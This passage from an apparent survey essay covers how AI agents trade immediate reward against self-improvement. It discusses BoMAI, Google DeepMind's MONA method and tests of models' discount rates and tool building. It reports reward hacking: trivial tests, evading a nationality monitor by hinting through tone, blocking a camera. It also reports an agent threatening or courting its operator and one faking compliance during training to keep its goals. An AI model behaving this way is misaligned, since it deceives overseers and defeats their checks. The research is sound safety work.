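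The argument depends mostly on this last assumption. Cohen and colleagues support it with evidence from a public reinforcement learning leaderboard, where programs that scored above the median used more memory in larger environments. This support is loose because it concerns the size of an environment, not mistaken beliefs about where reward comes from.

The theorem describes only what happens eventually. For the period before then, Cohen and colleagues argue informally that BoMAI would learn early on that opening the door ends its reward, well before it knew enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), a later paper, also makes only informal claims about this period. BoMAI also can't be run, because it would have to simulate the entire world and many alternatives to it.

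The theorem also doesn't rule out every kind of self-improvement. BoMAI has no reason to get better hardware from outside, and like AIXI it would not benefit from a faster processor, because computing time isn't part of the model. But it could use the early steps of an episode to get more reward in the later ones, for example by asking the operator for useful information. It could also use those steps to win the operator's confidence, since a convincing answer gets as much reward as a correct one.

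Cohen and colleagues consider the more serious possibility that BoMAI might threaten to cause damage outside the room unless it gets a high reward. They reply that the threat would hardly be credible, because the operator could defeat it by doing nothing after leaving. This defence is weaker if the operator doesn't realise that an action would carry out the threat.

### Short-sighted training with a far-sighted overseer

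An agent that maximises immediate reward will do poorly at any job that needs preparation. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind try to keep the safety of short sight without losing all of the preparation. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. The agent learns to choose the action with the highest value of

*r*^I + *r*^A,

where *r*^I is the immediate reward and *r*^A is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. Later rewards never reach the earlier actions that led to them, as they do in ordinary reinforcement learning. Any foresight in the agent's behaviour is supposed to come from the overseer.

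MONA is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward through several steps that work only in combination and that its designers wouldn't want. Such a hack has the same structure as an upgrade, since the agent does something unrewarding now to earn more later. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has an incentive to influence only the present state and rewards when it acts, while an ordinary agent also has an incentive to influence all later ones. The MONA agent may still have an incentive to mislead the overseer about its present action.

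They tested this in three settings, each time with the same rewards for an ordinary agent and a MONA agent:

- **Writing code.** A language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. An automated judge scored the tests for correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent typically repeated one trivial test ten times and wrote code that passed it without solving the problem. For a sorting problem, it tested a list that was already sorted and returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent earned less of the reward used in training but did better on separate, high-quality tests, in ten runs of each method.
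- **Deciding on loans.** The same model summarised a loan application and then decided on it from the summary alone, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. In this invented data, nationality predicted the rewarded decision every time, and the applicant's finances predicted it 70% of the time. A decision scored 1 if it matched and −1 if it didn't, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.4. The MONA agent scored about that. The ordinary agent scored more, with almost no penalties, because it learned to hint at nationality through the tone of the summary. When the researchers swapped the nationalities, its score fell sharply, and the MONA agent's did not.
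- **Pushing boxes.** On a grid of 16 squares, an agent earned 1 for each box it pushed into a hole and lost 0.01 for every move. A camera ended the episode when it saw a box go in. An agent with a long horizon learned to block the camera with one box and then push in both, while a MONA agent pushed in one box, as intended.

The box experiment comes closest to self-improvement, because a few extra moves, each with a penalty of 0.01, double the reward the agent can get. The incentive appeared gradually as the researchers lengthened the agent's horizon. The agent first failed at the task, then did it as intended, and then started to block the camera. When the overseer's approval was noisier, the agent needed a longer horizon to do well, but even with a lot of noise, some horizon gave good results without hacking. When blocking the camera required more boxes, the horizon could be longer before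 hacking appeared.

In each of these settings, the designers knew beforehand what the hack was, and none of the agents could make itself more capable. Another test, in which two agents bid against each other in auctions, was inconclusive because the ordinary agents never settled on the collusion the researchers expected them to learn. The evidence supports the narrower claim that myopic training can stop an agent from learning to prepare for rewards when it otherwise would have.

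### The overseer's horizon replaces the agent's

MONA lets an agent improve itself if the agent's overseer thinks it should. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent performs as well as one that maximises total reward if the overseer's approval equals the exact value of the best plan from the next state onward.

With 100 hours left, an ideal overseer would value an hour of training by the archive program at 2,400 pages, the most the program could still produce, and an hour of transcription at 2,380, including the 10 pages from that hour. The program would therefore train, although it considers only the present step. If the overseer instead assumed that the program would never finish any training, it would value an hour of training at 990 pages and an hour of transcription at 1,000, so the program would never train. MONA would still guarantee a result at least as good as the overseer's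 own plan of 1,000 pages, but not the 2,400.

Under MONA, the overseer decides whether the agent improves itself, which may well be what a designer wants. But the overseer has to judge upgrades well without seeing their results, because the protection fails if approval depends on outcomes. Farquhar and colleagues tested outcome-dependent approval in the loan setting by having a fixed copy of the model make the decision from each summary and rewarding the summary according to the result. The agent soon learned to convey nationality through the summary's tone again, and the fixed copy acted on it.

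This is awkward for self-improvement, because the obvious way to judge an upgrade is to run the upgraded system and measure it. An overseer that approved upgrades based on their measured results would restore the reward that MONA removes. At the other extreme, the overseer could approve only actions that would help carry out the overseer's own plan. Farquhar and colleagues consider this one of the safest options and also the most restrictive. They expect that in many cases the best overseer will predict how useful an action will be without observing its results.

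Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, examined how well approval works when a program has to learn it. He first confirmed the original result using the MONA team's released data, without repeating the full training. The ordinary agent blocked the camera in 91.5% of cases and behaved as intended in 7.7%, while the MONA agent never blocked the camera and behaved as intended in 99.9%. Heath then replaced the ideal approval with two trained classifiers, one predicting intended behaviour and the other hacking, and used the difference between their predictions as the reward.

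In the best run with learned approval, the agent never hacked, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath attributes this to too little training, which is plausible because the run had 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments. The absence of hacking is therefore weak evidence that learned approval is safe, since an agent that has barely learned the task may not have learned to hack it either.

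### What short sight gives up

Farquhar and colleagues accept that a MONA agent will usually earn less reward than an ordinary one. Their example is AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game of Go against the champion Lee Sedol. Top players at first took the move for a blunder and later recognised it as brilliant. An overseer who couldn't see the point of the move would not have approved it, so a MONA agent would have been unlikely to learn it. For present systems, Farquhar and colleagues think it is better to detect and correct reward hacking than to use MONA, which they developed for systems whose plans people can no longer evaluate.

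The loss can be much larger when a job needs preparation that the overseer doesn't foresee. In the worst case Tětek and colleagues describe, an impatient agent loses most of what it could have achieved. Developers who compete to offer the most capable system therefore have a reason to lengthen its horizon, which brings back the incentive to invest.

A slightly longer horizon isn't always better, though. Farquhar and colleagues construct a case in which an agent that looks one step ahead happens to take the path with the best total, 91, while one that looks two steps ahead takes a path that ends at −91. To allow more foresight, they count the next *M* steps in full, followed by the overseer's approval for the state after that. This is a receding horizon, so an agent that could improve itself quickly enough might postpone action indefinitely, unless the overseer's approval or the end of the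 task stopped it.

Step length also matters, because MONA doesn't protect against a hack that fits within a single step, such as code that lists the expected answers to the tests. It also doesn't protect against an upgrade that an agent can make and use within one step. Farquhar and colleagues advise making steps small enough that the agent can't do unacceptable damage in any one of them, but they acknowledge that nobody knows how small that would be for a strongly superhuman system.

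### Far-sighted aims from short-sighted training

MONA changes what training rewards, but training can produce aims that the rewards don't require. *Non-myopia stories* describes several ways this could happen to the stamp collector, whose developers reward it at the end of each day for that day's stamps.

A second, slower layer of selection can bring back the incentive to self-improve even when the reward is short-sighted. Suppose developers train 100 copies of an AI that is rewarded each day for the stamps it collected that day, and every 50 days they replace the 50 worst performers with copies of the 50 best. A copy that collects 10 stamps a day will have 500 by then. One that spends the first day building a tool that raises its output by 10% will have 539. The tool-builder gets no reward on the first day, but the slower selection favours it, so training encourages far-sighted behaviour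 that nobody wrote into the reward.

According to *Non-myopia stories*, Krueger and colleagues found in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* that adding an outer loop of selection sometimes led to non-myopic behaviour in both reinforcement learning and supervised learning (learning from examples with known answers). A commenter pointed out that a simple learning program in their paper sometimes took a non-myopic action without an outer loop.

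Developers also select informally when they compare several training setups and keep the one that works best. This is much weaker than automated selection, because choosing the best of ten setups provides only about 3.3 bits of information, or three to four yes-or-no choices. *Non-myopia stories* leaves open whether that is enough to make an AI far-sighted.

Training may also produce long-term aims if it tends to find the simplest goal that fits the rewards. "Collect as many stamps as possible" is a simpler goal than "collect as many stamps as possible before midnight". A language model might also take on a person's long-term aims while imitating that person. Either could happen even if far-sighted behaviour earned no extra reward during training.

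A myopic agent could also cooperate with its past and future versions. Today's stamp collector might reason that yesterday's version thinks as it does, so building a useful tool for tomorrow would be a sign that yesterday's version built one for today. *Non-myopia stories* notes that training would normally remove this behaviour, since preparing for tomorrow reduces today's reward.

*Non-myopia stories* attributes to Evan Hubinger another argument, that training could make an agent far-sighted because far-sightedness earns more reward. If the stamp collector is rewarded for every colour of stamp but wants only blue ones, it misses other stamps and earns less. If training made it care about blue stamps indefinitely far into the future, it might collect every colour for now, to avoid further changes to its goals, and return to blue stamps later. It would then earn more reward during training.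 This could happen only if the agent understood its own training and training could lengthen its horizon more easily than correct its goal. The changed agent would want many more blue stamps in the future, so it would have a strong reason to improve itself.

These stories treat the trained system as something that pursues a goal. Another commenter objected that training on stamps would produce behaviours like those that had earned stamps before, not an agent that plans to maximise stamps. If so, the system might repeat an act of self-improvement that training had rewarded, but it wouldn't look for new upgrades. Someone replied that planners would win out because they can adjust to a foreseeable change before losing any reward. The objector answered that planning wins only if the agent's model of the world is accurate, nothing exploits the model's mistakes, and no simpler policy does as well.

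### Ngo's objection to far-sighted approval

Richard Ngo's *Arguments against myopic training* (2020) argues that training that looks only one step ahead can still produce an AI that chooses actions for their long-term effects, which applies directly to MONA. *Non-myopia stories* gives the example of an AI that adds features to a company's software. After each feature, a person scores it by estimating how many users it will attract. To earn a high score, the AI may learn to predict how many users each possible feature would bring and build the one that would bring the most. The AI would then be choosing features for their long-term effect on the company, even though its training looks only one feature ahead.

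If the same person also scores changes to the AI's own tools by how much they will help in the coming years, the AI will learn to plan its own improvement. The training horizon then doesn't predict how far ahead the trained AI will plan.

MONA gives a partial answer. The AI in Ngo's example is rewarded for what the scorer expects to happen rather than what does happen. It has no reason to use a strategy that would work but that the scorer wouldn't understand, because that strategy won't raise its score. Its far-sighted behaviour should therefore stay within what the scorer can follow. Farquhar and colleagues regard this as the main benefit, and think the remaining hacks, which fit in one step, are often easier to detect.

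That reply addresses the incentives during training, but Ngo is also concerned about what the system learns from them. An AI that has learned to predict long-term effects might start to pursue them for their own sake, guided by its own predictions, which would be more accurate than the overseer's. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this risk, stating that MONA removes only the incentive that reinforcement learning provides, and that a model whose developers have given it a "character" might pursue reward hacks that its training never encouraged.

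### Whether capable agents tend to be patient

Some alignment researchers see nothing unnatural in a highly capable agent that cares only about the near future, such as an AI that would rather have one paperclip now than a hundred a minute later. They appeal to the orthogonality thesis, the view that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal, and conclude that such an agent would not give up present reward to gain resources or ability.

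Their opponents agree that such an agent is possible but think that ordinary methods are very unlikely to produce it. The skills needed to achieve near-term results, such as modelling the world and overcoming obstacles, also work for long-term ones. They argue that nobody knows how to separate thinking about the long term from caring about it, so most systems that think about the long term will probably care about it too. They add that making an AI myopic in the relevant sense would remove its convergent instrumental goals, so it must be at least as hard as removing those goals.

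BoMAI shows that an agent can, in theory, combine great ability with a short horizon, so the opponents are right not to call the combination impossible. It doesn't show that training would find such an agent, because its designers wrote the horizon into a formula that nobody can run. The argument that great ability is hard to separate from long-term goals fits with the stamp collector's simpler, unlimited goal. But that argument is an analogy about how skills generalise, and people can understand long-term plans without pursuing them, as when someone understands a pension scheme but doesn't save for old age.

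An agent with a horizon of a hundred-millionth of a second could be perfectly rational by its own standards, but people want things that take days or years, so they will try to build agents that can deliver them. On this view, developers would choose long horizons even if intelligence itself did not require them.

The argument that a rational agent's discount rate should match facts about the world, such as how quickly paperclips decay or the real rate of interest, holds only for the part of discounting that stands for risk. An agent that assumes a 50% daily chance of being stopped when the true chance is 1% has a false belief, and better reasoning would correct it. An agent that uses a high *r* because it cares less about later results has made no mistake that evidence could reveal. If it discounts exponentially, it also has no reason to make itself more patient, as Tětek and colleagues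 found. An agent with a fixed window that moves forward does have a reason to change itself, because its later versions will abandon its plans. But it would gain by fixing the date its window ends, not by extending the window.

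## What present AI systems show

To apply these rules, an agent would have to estimate its own delays, gains and remaining time. In most present AI systems, developers make these estimates and decide when a system works on itself, for how long, and how to judge the result. An improvement that was worth the delay may therefore be only weak evidence that the system would have chosen it.

### Answering requests or building tools

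A company that runs an online coding agent can use its processors to answer today's requests or to build tools that make later answers cheaper. *Serve Now or Improve Later?* derives the latest time at which it is still worthwhile to start building:

*t*\* = *H* − τ − *C*/(λ*au*).

*H* is the time at which requests of this kind stop arriving, τ is how long it takes to build, test and publish the tool, and *C* is what remains to be spent on it. λ is the number of matching requests per unit of time, *a* is the fraction of them that use the tool, and *u* is the net value of each use, in the same unit as *C*. The tool yields λ*au* per unit of time, so it takes *C*/(λ*au*) to recover *C*. The operator needs enough time before *H* to both finish the tool and recover *C*.

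Suppose an AI receives two requests a minute that a tool could help with, uses the tool for half of them, and saves 300 tokens (the word fragments a language model reads and writes) each time. If the tool takes 5 minutes and 3,000 tokens to build, it saves that many tokens in 10 minutes of use, so work on it must start at least 15 minutes before the requests stop. Halfway through building, only 2.5 minutes and 1,500 tokens of work remain, so finishing is worthwhile if the requests will continue for more than 7.5 minutes, regardless of the tokens already used.

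This is the break-even rule for a fixed deadline in other symbols, with *a* added. In a test where the system wrote reusable guidance for programming tasks, 27 of the 53 requests that could have used the guidance did so. With different serving software, 38 of 89 did. An operator who assumed that every eligible request used the guidance would expect repayment in about half the time it takes.

In the main experiment with tools, the small language model Qwen3.5-9B answered requests and wrote the tools, and the system published each tool once it passed eight test inputs. Requests came in four 24-second blocks. Each block had 48 requests under sustained demand, only the first 12 of those under stopped demand, and two under sparse demand. The table compares never building tools with three rules for deciding when to build. The first checks only the remaining time. The second, the paper's scheduler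 LearnSched, also estimates whether a tool will save enough work to justify building it. The third is given all requests in advance.

| Demand | Rule | Tokens | Correct answers on time | Tokens per correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sustained | Never build | 72,351 | 53 of 192 | 1,365 |
| Sustained | Check time left | 24,294 | 164 of 192 | 148 |
| Sustained | LearnSched | 23,447 | 171 of 192 | 137 |
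| Stopped | Check time left | 16,418 | 30 of 48 | 547 |
| Stopped | LearnSched | 16,380 | 34 of 48 | 482 |
| Stopped | Advance knowledge | 13,256 | 33 of 48 | 402 |
| Sparse | Check time left | 7,648 | 4 of 8 | 1,912 |
| Sparse | LearnSched | 4,624 | 5 of 8 | 925 |
| Sparse | Advance knowledge | 2,964 | 5 of 8 | 593 |

Under sustained demand, building tools more than tripled the number of correct answers while using a third of the tokens. LearnSched and the simple rule made the same building decisions, and most of LearnSched's small lead came from the tokens used for answering, so the lead is not evidence of better investment. Under sparse demand, LearnSched got one more correct answer than never building would have, but used 1,660 more tokens.

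Across the three patterns, nine of LearnSched's builds used more tokens than they later saved. Together they used 5,649 tokens, about an eighth of LearnSched's total. The simple rule had 13 such builds, which used 8,711 tokens. Passing the tests showed that a tool worked, but the operator still had to guess whether enough requests would need it.

The result can also reverse if the operator is short of processor time instead of tokens. In another run with sustained demand, a rule that counted tokens used 74% fewer tokens than never building tools, but 86% more processor time. Two of the tools had to be used 2 and 3 times to save as many tokens as building them took, but 5 and 80 times to save as much processor time. The second tool needed 80 uses because building it took 4,294 milliseconds of processor time and each answer it replaced took only 54. A rule that counted processor time cut it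 by 71% but lost 32 correct answers. When demand stopped early, the same rule cut processor time by 86% and lost no correct answers.

The tool experiment used real model calls, but the paper tested its main claim, about timing, mostly in simulation. After a processor has worked on improving the system, it needs about 70 seconds before it can answer requests again, unless the operator keeps the answering software in memory. It may therefore be better to postpone a worthwhile improvement until a longer idle period. In one simulated case, waiting delayed the finished improvement by 5 seconds and saved 70 seconds of processor time. This case is an exception to the rule that an agent whose deadline is certain should do all its improving first, because that rule assumes that switching between improving and acting takes no time.

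In 91 of 1,920 simulated scenarios, LearnSched did better than a simpler rule that counted the same costs. The two tied in the other 1,829. LearnSched's average advantage was 1.1%. When the answering software stayed in memory and could resume in half a second, the two rules always tied. The simulation used an assumed price for memory and gave every rule the schedule of idle periods in advance. The paper also leaves out the cost of maintaining tools as tasks change.

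A much smaller experiment in Lu (2026), *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents*, also favours simple rules. After its tasks changed, a program that could revise how it chose questions learned much faster than one that couldn't. A rule that picked the most useful question available each time did better still and used less computing.

In all of these cases, people wrote the rule for when to improve. Qwen3.5-9B wrote tools when the scheduler prompted it to, and did not decide whether they were worth building.

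### How much use a self-improvement needs

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding agent that rewrites its own code. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine makes a change only after proving that it is useful, but this agent makes the change and then tests it. The system keeps an archive of its versions, picks one, has it modify itself, and adds the result to the archive if it can still edit code. The underlying language model stays the same, so the improvements are to the tools and procedures around it.

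After 80 rounds, the best version solved 50% of a sample of problems from SWE-bench, a set of real problems in open-source Python projects. The first version solved 20%. The run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. Testing a version on 60 problems cost about $350, or $5.83 a problem, so $22,000 would have paid for about 3,770 attempts by the first version, which would have solved about 754 problems. The improved version solves 30 more problems per hundred attempts, so it needs about 2,500 attempts to make up for those 754. Improving first is therefore worthwhile if the total budget for improvement and problem solving is more than about $36,700.

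That figure assumes that the versions cost the same to run. Zhang and colleagues report that the better ones cost more, partly because they learned to attempt a problem several times and choose among the answers. If the best version cost twice as much per problem, the required budget would rise to $110,000. If it cost two and a half times as much, the improvement would never recover its cost through more solutions per dollar. It could still be worthwhile if the solutions were valuable enough. If each solution is worth $100 and the best version costs twice as much to run, it recovers the $22,000 after about 910 problems.

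The team also ran a cheaper version in which the first agent made all the modifications and never benefited from them. That run cost about $10,000 and reached 39%. If all versions cost the same to use, a user with less than about $20,500 should not improve the agent, one with between about $20,500 and $64,500 should choose the cheaper run, and one with more should pay for full self-improvement.

The gains may be smaller than the headline figures. On Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, the best version scored 38% on the 50 exercises that guided the search but 30.7% on the full set, where the first version scored 14.2%. An upgrade also has to keep working when the underlying model changes. The version that the search found for SWE-bench raised the score of a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from 19% to 59.5%. The version found for Polyglot, however, added little more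 than one percentage point to the scores of two Claude models. A developer who changes models often may replace the model before such an upgrade has made up for the resources spent on it.

Two of the changes that led to the best SWE-bench version lowered the score. A variant of the system that always modified the best version so far reached only 39.7%. Both results fit the earlier point that testing only the next small step can miss the value of groundwork. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a successor, the Huxley–Gödel Machine, which guides its search using the results of all of a version's descendants.

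*Group-Evolving Agents* (2026) estimates that a full run of the Darwin Gödel Machine with newer models costs about $13,000 on SWE-bench and $1,500 on Polyglot. Most of that cost is for testing, as Turchin's chess example would suggest. The paper's own method costs about the same. Of the changes listed for its best agent, the first four together raised the score by 52 percentage points and the last three by 8. If the changes are listed in the order they were made, the rate of improvement fell sharply, and a designer who had only a little work for the agent should have stopped after the fourth.

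A search for a small improvement can quickly save more computing time than it used if the improvement is applied widely enough. AlphaEvolve is a Google system in which a language model proposes programs and automatic tests select among them. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), it found a scheduling rule that recovered an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources. At that rate, a search that used all of Google's computers for a day would take 143 days to save as much computing time as it used, while one that used 0.1% of them for a month would take just over four days. AlphaEvolve also made a calculation in the training of Google's Gemini models 23% faster. If that calculation took up 5% of a training run, the whole run would be a little under 1% shorter.

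AlphaEvolve can use Gemini models, so training them faster could eventually improve AlphaEvolve too. But AlphaEvolve did not weigh that benefit against other work. Zhang and colleagues also fixed the Darwin Gödel Machine's number of rounds, its archive and how it picked versions to modify, and a separate language model suggested each change. The Darwin Gödel Machine had no other work to give up. Live-SWE-Agent, another system in the survey, comes closer to choosing for itself, because it changes its own tools while working on a software problem.

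### What language models' answers reveal about patience

If a model could choose when to improve itself, its discount rate would affect that choice. Researchers have mostly tried to measure models' discount rates by asking them to choose between sums of money. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), models chose between $1,000 now and an amount from $500 to $30,000 after a delay of 1 to 60 months. For each delay, the researchers estimated the later sum that a model valued as much as $1,000 now. If that sum were $2,000 for a 12-month delay, the model would value a dollar in 12 months at 50 cents today.

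GPT-4o's answers fitted a hyperbolic curve closely and an exponential one poorly. The hyperbolic fit was better for larger models. The paper's conclusion that larger models give considerable weight to the future doesn't follow from the shape of the curve. A hyperbolic discounter can be very impatient about the next few days, and may keep putting off an upgrade it plans to make, as the archive program did.

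The main analysis also excluded models whose answers gave no consistent curve, and there may be many of them. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) tested models with similar questions about sums of roughly $25, $55 and $85. A model with ordinary discounting should choose the later sum more often as the extra payment grows. Most of the models, including several that reason at length before answering, did not do so. The two results may be compatible, because the 2026 tests included small models such as Qwen3-4B, and the hyperbolic pattern was clearest in large ones. Even so, the results make it unsafe to assume that a given model has a discount rate.

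A model's explanation of its choices is also weak evidence of how it discounts. In a transcript in *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025), a model chooses between a sum in one week and 20 cents in four weeks. It takes the earlier sum when that is at least 17 cents, switches to the later one at 16, and explains the switch as the hyperbolic discounting common in people. But a single switching point fits both hyperbolic and exponential discounting, and telling them apart takes choices over at least two different delays. If the discounting is exponential, the switch implies a rate of 5–7% a week. An agent with that rate should still accept a 25% gain in output that takes three weeks to achieve, so the rate would hardly affect how an agent decides to spend an afternoon.

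Questions about money are also a weak test because a person's best answer depends on interest rates and on what the money could buy, and a language model has no money to invest or spend. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) favours forced choices because they separate preference from effort, attention and planning. This makes the measurement cleaner, but it leaves out abilities that an agent needs when deciding whether to build a tool. The paper also says that researchers have to check whether a model's preferences stay the same across contexts.

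*Utility Engineering* compared models' choices with their answers to open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire. The largest models named the option their choices ranked highest just over 60% of the time. Both measures are only answers, since no model had to give anything up. How a model uses a limited budget is better evidence.

### When agents choose for themselves

A direct test of the break-even rule would offer an agent an upgrade, vary the time it has left, and record when it starts to improve itself. The nearest published tests either keep the amount of remaining work fixed or offer no lasting upgrade. These tests still show whether models invest too much or too little when they decide for themselves.

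The closest test is *AllocBench* (Wang and Xu, 2026), which gave a model 60 mathematical problems of eight kinds and let it write at most three reusable scripts. Three kinds appeared about 17 times each and the other five about twice each, but the model did not know which kinds were common. Waiting for a second example of a kind before writing a script gives up the script's benefit on one problem, while wasting a script on a rare kind gives up that benefit on about 15. Writing a script at first sight therefore makes sense only if the chance that the kind is rare is below about 7%. That chance was at least 15%, so waiting was better.

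The researchers posed the same choice in four forms, which ranged from deciding which coloured balls to keep, to writing scripts that had to work. The table gives the share of commitments that each model made the first time it saw each form.

| Model | Coloured balls | Problems, no code | Code required but not checked | Working scripts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28% | 33% | 99% | 100% |
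| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4% | 0% | 92% | 99% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 15% | 29% | 85% | 88% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24% | 0% | 39% | 100% |

All four models mostly waited in a game with coloured balls but almost never did when they had to write working scripts. In the ball game, Opus 4.8 reasoned that it was "still gathering information". With scripts, it started on the problem it was given and mentioned the budget only when little was left. In a version that put a visible price on building, the models adjusted their choices to the price in the ball game but not when they had to write code. Training a smaller open model on the ball game reduced how often it committed at first sight in that game from 74% to 6%, but did not improve its choices about scripts.

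The models in this test invested too early, but the limit of three scripts kept them from investing too much. Building a script took no time away from the other problems, so the test doesn't measure whether the models would give up too much output to improve. It does show that a model can reason well about an investment in the abstract and ignore that reasoning when the investment is a piece of code, which is a reason to distrust measurements of patience based on choices between sums of money.

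In other tests, models invested too little. *R³-Bench* (2026) gave models sets of problems with a shared budget for reasoning. When the budget was tight, most models failed mainly because they had spent it on the wrong problems. With a looser budget, the most common failure for four of the models was to stop partway through a problem they could solve on its own, even though the budget allowed them to finish it. This accounted for 38% to 67% of their failures. *InnovatorBench* (2025) describes a research agent that stopped a 10-hour training job, with about 21 hours of its budget left, to look for a more efficient method and ended up with a worse result. This is a single case, and the agent abandoned one improvement to search for another, so it is hard to class as simple impatience.

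Agents may also ignore how large their budget is. In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025), a search agent using Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 13.8 searches when allowed 30 and 14.2 when allowed 100, with almost the same accuracy. It used less than half of the smaller allowance, so the larger one removed no real constraint. But an agent that follows the break-even rule should at least consider preparing for longer when it has three times the resources, and this one seems to have stopped at the first plausible answer in both cases.

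Models often explore too little as well. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), an agent chose which of two other agents to delegate work to in each of 50 rounds, and one of the two was better. A standard rule for such problems, which favours options it has little evidence about, chose the better agent in most rounds and occasionally tried the other. The language models usually committed to one agent within the first few rounds, and in many runs it was the worse one. With almost all 50 rounds left, they would have lost very little by trying both a few more times.

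*Learn2Play Bench* (2026) found a similar failure in agents that learn unfamiliar games by playing them. In one run of a game about combining ingredients into gems, Claude Opus 5 decided after several failed attempts that more valuable gems were impossible, and kept repeating the recipes it knew. The same model did learn from a mistake in a game about an inn. It gave away the only room that was safe for a later guest, and in the next episode it kept such rooms free.

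How much a model learned also depended on the software around it. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each performed better and learned more in their own maker's coding software (Claude Code and Codex, respectively) than in OpenCode. The designers of that software therefore influence how much an agent gains from experience, even when the agent chooses every move.
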